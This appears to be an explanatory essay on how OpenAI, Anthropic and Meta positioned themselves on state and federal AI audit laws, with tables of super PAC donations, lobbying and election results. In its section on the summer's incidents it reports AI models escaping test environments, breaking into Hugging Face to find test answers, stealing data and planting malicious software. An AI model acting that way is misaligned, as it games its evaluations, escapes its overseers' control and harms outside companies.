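OpenAI first supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from many lawsuits, then one that created no new liability. Politico described the state laws OpenAI favored in May as having little regulatory force. OpenAI's federal blueprint would also not let CAISI block a model. On 28 May, Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to a political network that OpenAI's president helped to fund, supported the second Illinois bill but warned that badly run audits could become "politicized or ineffective", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

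The order of events suggests that self-interest may have shaped Anthropic's position. On 10 June it published its framework, which included a possible government power to block deployments. Two days later the Commerce Department made it cut off foreign users' access to two models. By October its draft bill required Commerce to persuade a judge before stopping anything. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and trying to protect itself. He quotes Mowshowitz's similar view that Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against it more than it fears the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

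Anthropic replied that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, which is compatible with that criticism. After June the company had good reason to fear that the power would be misused, and it could be right about that risk while also acting in its own interest.

Fear of officials explains the details of both companies' proposals better than any other motive. The companies have been more willing to accept inspection than to give someone else the power to act on the results. But this fear doesn't explain why Amodei asked on 30 November for a broad government power to stop models, or why he rejected a liability shield for companies that comply with AI laws. He wrote this after six weeks of criticism, so he may have been repairing Anthropic's reputation.

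### Who paid for the election campaigns?

Much of the political money in 2025 and 2026 went to *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't donate directly to candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a $100 million network to support AI-friendly politicians from both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the industry, according to Fortune (2025). Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, followed a few months later. Its parent is the nonprofit Public First Action.

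The dates and amounts of the personal gifts below come from federal filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. Meta's figures come from a New York Times report cited in Anastasakos (2026), *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

| Who paid | Recipient | Amount and date | Could it pay for election campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz, personally | Leading the Future | $25 million on 22 August 2025 and $25 million on 11 February 2026 | Yes |
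| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, personally | Leading the Future | $25 million on 12 September 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 and $20 million in July 2026 | No, under Anthropic's terms |
| Dario Amodei, personally | Public First's super PAC | $1 million on 4 May 2026 | Yes |
| Five other Anthropic employees, personally | Public First's super PAC | About $2.2 million in June 2026 | Yes |
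| Meta | Two of its own political committees | $65 million, of which they refunded $25 million in July and August 2026 | Yes, in state races |

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Leading the Future's main committee had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026. The network claimed more than $140 million the next month, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The larger figure may include pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, a part of the network that doesn't have to name its donors.

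OpenAI is not in the table. The company said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating Leading the Future.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane had advised on setting up the network and that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had named OpenAI as one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever funded any of its groups, and OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved. Federal filings support the funding denial for the super PACs, but they can't show whether OpenAI funded Build American AI. Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds his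 group, so he may have counted the Brockmans' gift as OpenAI's.

In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) linked Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action to candidates, but Anthropic said in July that neither of its gifts could be used to influence an election. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, so it could have made that transfer without Anthropic's money. But a restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly. If a nonprofit already planned to spend $20 million on public education, a $20 million gift for education frees the same amount for elections.

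Meta has been more direct about its interests, saying it supports candidates whose positions are consistent with its policy views and "business interests".

### Voters, staff and changes of course

Lehane has admitted to one political calculation, that the large Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway. This explains why OpenAI worked with state legislators, but not why it accepted Illinois's audit requirement when it could have asked for a law without one.

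Pressure from employees may explain more. OpenAI staff questioned Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May, Transformer reported, and some were also unhappy about the Illinois liability shield. OpenAI disowned the shield that month. The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million, but by 1 October Greg Brockman had decided not to give the second half, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. He told staff that it had become "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes his decision to pressure from employees.

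Competition for researchers makes it harder to separate principles from interests. A developer depends on a small number of researchers who could easily find work at a rival. If those researchers care about safety, the company has a commercial reason to support safety laws, whatever its executives believe.

Voters have also become more hostile. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, the polling group AP-NORC reported that 64 percent of US adults held that view and 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. The MassINC poll on state oversight of powerful models is more relevant to audits, but Anthropic paid for it. Neither poll shows whether voters want audits in particular. Someone who wants AI to slow down might prefer a moratorium, and few people have had reason to consider how a compliance audit differs from an adequacy assessment.

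Leading the Future also changed its message during 2026. In 2025 it helped run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2026 it endorsed New York's RAISE Act, after spending millions against Alex Bores, a lead sponsor of that law who was running for Congress. Transformer suggests the network was trying to satisfy two sets of backers, because OpenAI had moved toward stronger state laws while Andreessen Horowitz had not.

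Meta's committees returned $25 million to the company over the summer. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. The company may have changed its policy or worried about voters, or the committees may not have needed the money.

### Did the money change anything?

The Bores race shows that spending totals prove little. Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against Bores, Public First's spent $13.2 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary. The side that spent less got the result it wanted, but Bores might have lost without any advertising.

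According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), that one race took about two-fifths of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general elections. Sledge's sources think the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become.

Leading the Future's biggest general election bet was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that she lost in November, as did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money that crypto and AI super PACs spent on competitive races went to support losing candidates. The crypto industry supplied most of that money.

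Even a victory would have been weak evidence that voters opposed audits. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Someone who voted for either candidate because of these ads was not expressing a view about AI.

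The effect of lobbying on legislation is easier to see. For example, legislators removed SB 53's audit clause to address opponents' concerns. Lehane also says OpenAI shaped the California and New York laws, although a lobbyist has reason to exaggerate his influence.

Six large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, hired 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One in The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. The count indicates how much the companies cared about policy but not what they asked for, and some of Anthropic's lobbyists may have been asking for audits.

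### What the summer's incidents can explain

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. According to Freedman and Hadfield, the models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. In one case they had stolen data, and in another they had planted malicious software. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterward.

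Nobody had noticed Anthropic's break-ins at the time. This is good evidence for outside checks, because a company can't report an incident it has missed. Anthropic also deserves some credit for looking for the break-ins and disclosing them.

The incidents help explain Amodei's September call for embedded evaluators, since he cited the attack on Hugging Face when he made it. They can't explain Anthropic's June framework, which Anthropic published before OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own records. OpenAI's main changes also began before July.

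| Date | OpenAI's position | Other events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Asks California to accept federal or European commitments instead of its own rules | Leading the Future starts |
| May 2026 | Disowns the Illinois liability shield and supports the audit bill | Staff question Lehane; Illinois senators negotiate a compromise |
| 2 June 2026 | Proposes yearly audits under federal law | OpenAI had distanced itself from Leading the Future the day before |
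| July 2026 | Endorses a Massachusetts bill that probably contains no audit | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 18–19 August 2026 | Asks Massachusetts to follow Illinois instead of requiring evaluations | Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own |
| 9 September 2026 | Calls for mandatory national rules and endorses four California bills | All four bills have already passed the legislature |

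OpenAI gives a different reason for its September position. Lehane wrote that a "recent jump in capabilities" had led the company to reconsider some of the California bills, and he mentioned Astra, its newest model. His explanation is plausible, given the progress in AI research agents that he described.

But OpenAI gave up little by making the endorsement. Governor Newsom signed the two bills about auditors on the day Lehane announced it, and neither bill requires a developer to hire an auditor. Three weeks earlier, when the Hugging Face break-in was already public, OpenAI was still resisting the Massachusetts evaluations, which would have required much more of it.

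Timing alone can't show whether a developer supports audits out of principle or interest. Suppose Larkfield endorses audits a week after its model breaks into another company's computers. The break-in may have frightened its managers, but they may also have wanted to head off a harsher law or calm researchers who were threatening to leave. OpenAI was in a similar position in September, with a more capable model, unhappy staff, hostile voters and an election two months away.

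A better test is a case in which a company's stated reason and its interests would lead it to different positions, and Massachusetts may soon provide one. OpenAI says models have become much more capable, but it wants Congress, not the states, to require technical assessments. If the current Congress ends without passing a law and OpenAI accepts the Massachusetts evaluations, its explanation will be much easier to believe. If it still opposes them, its preference for federal rules will look more like a way to avoid the checks.
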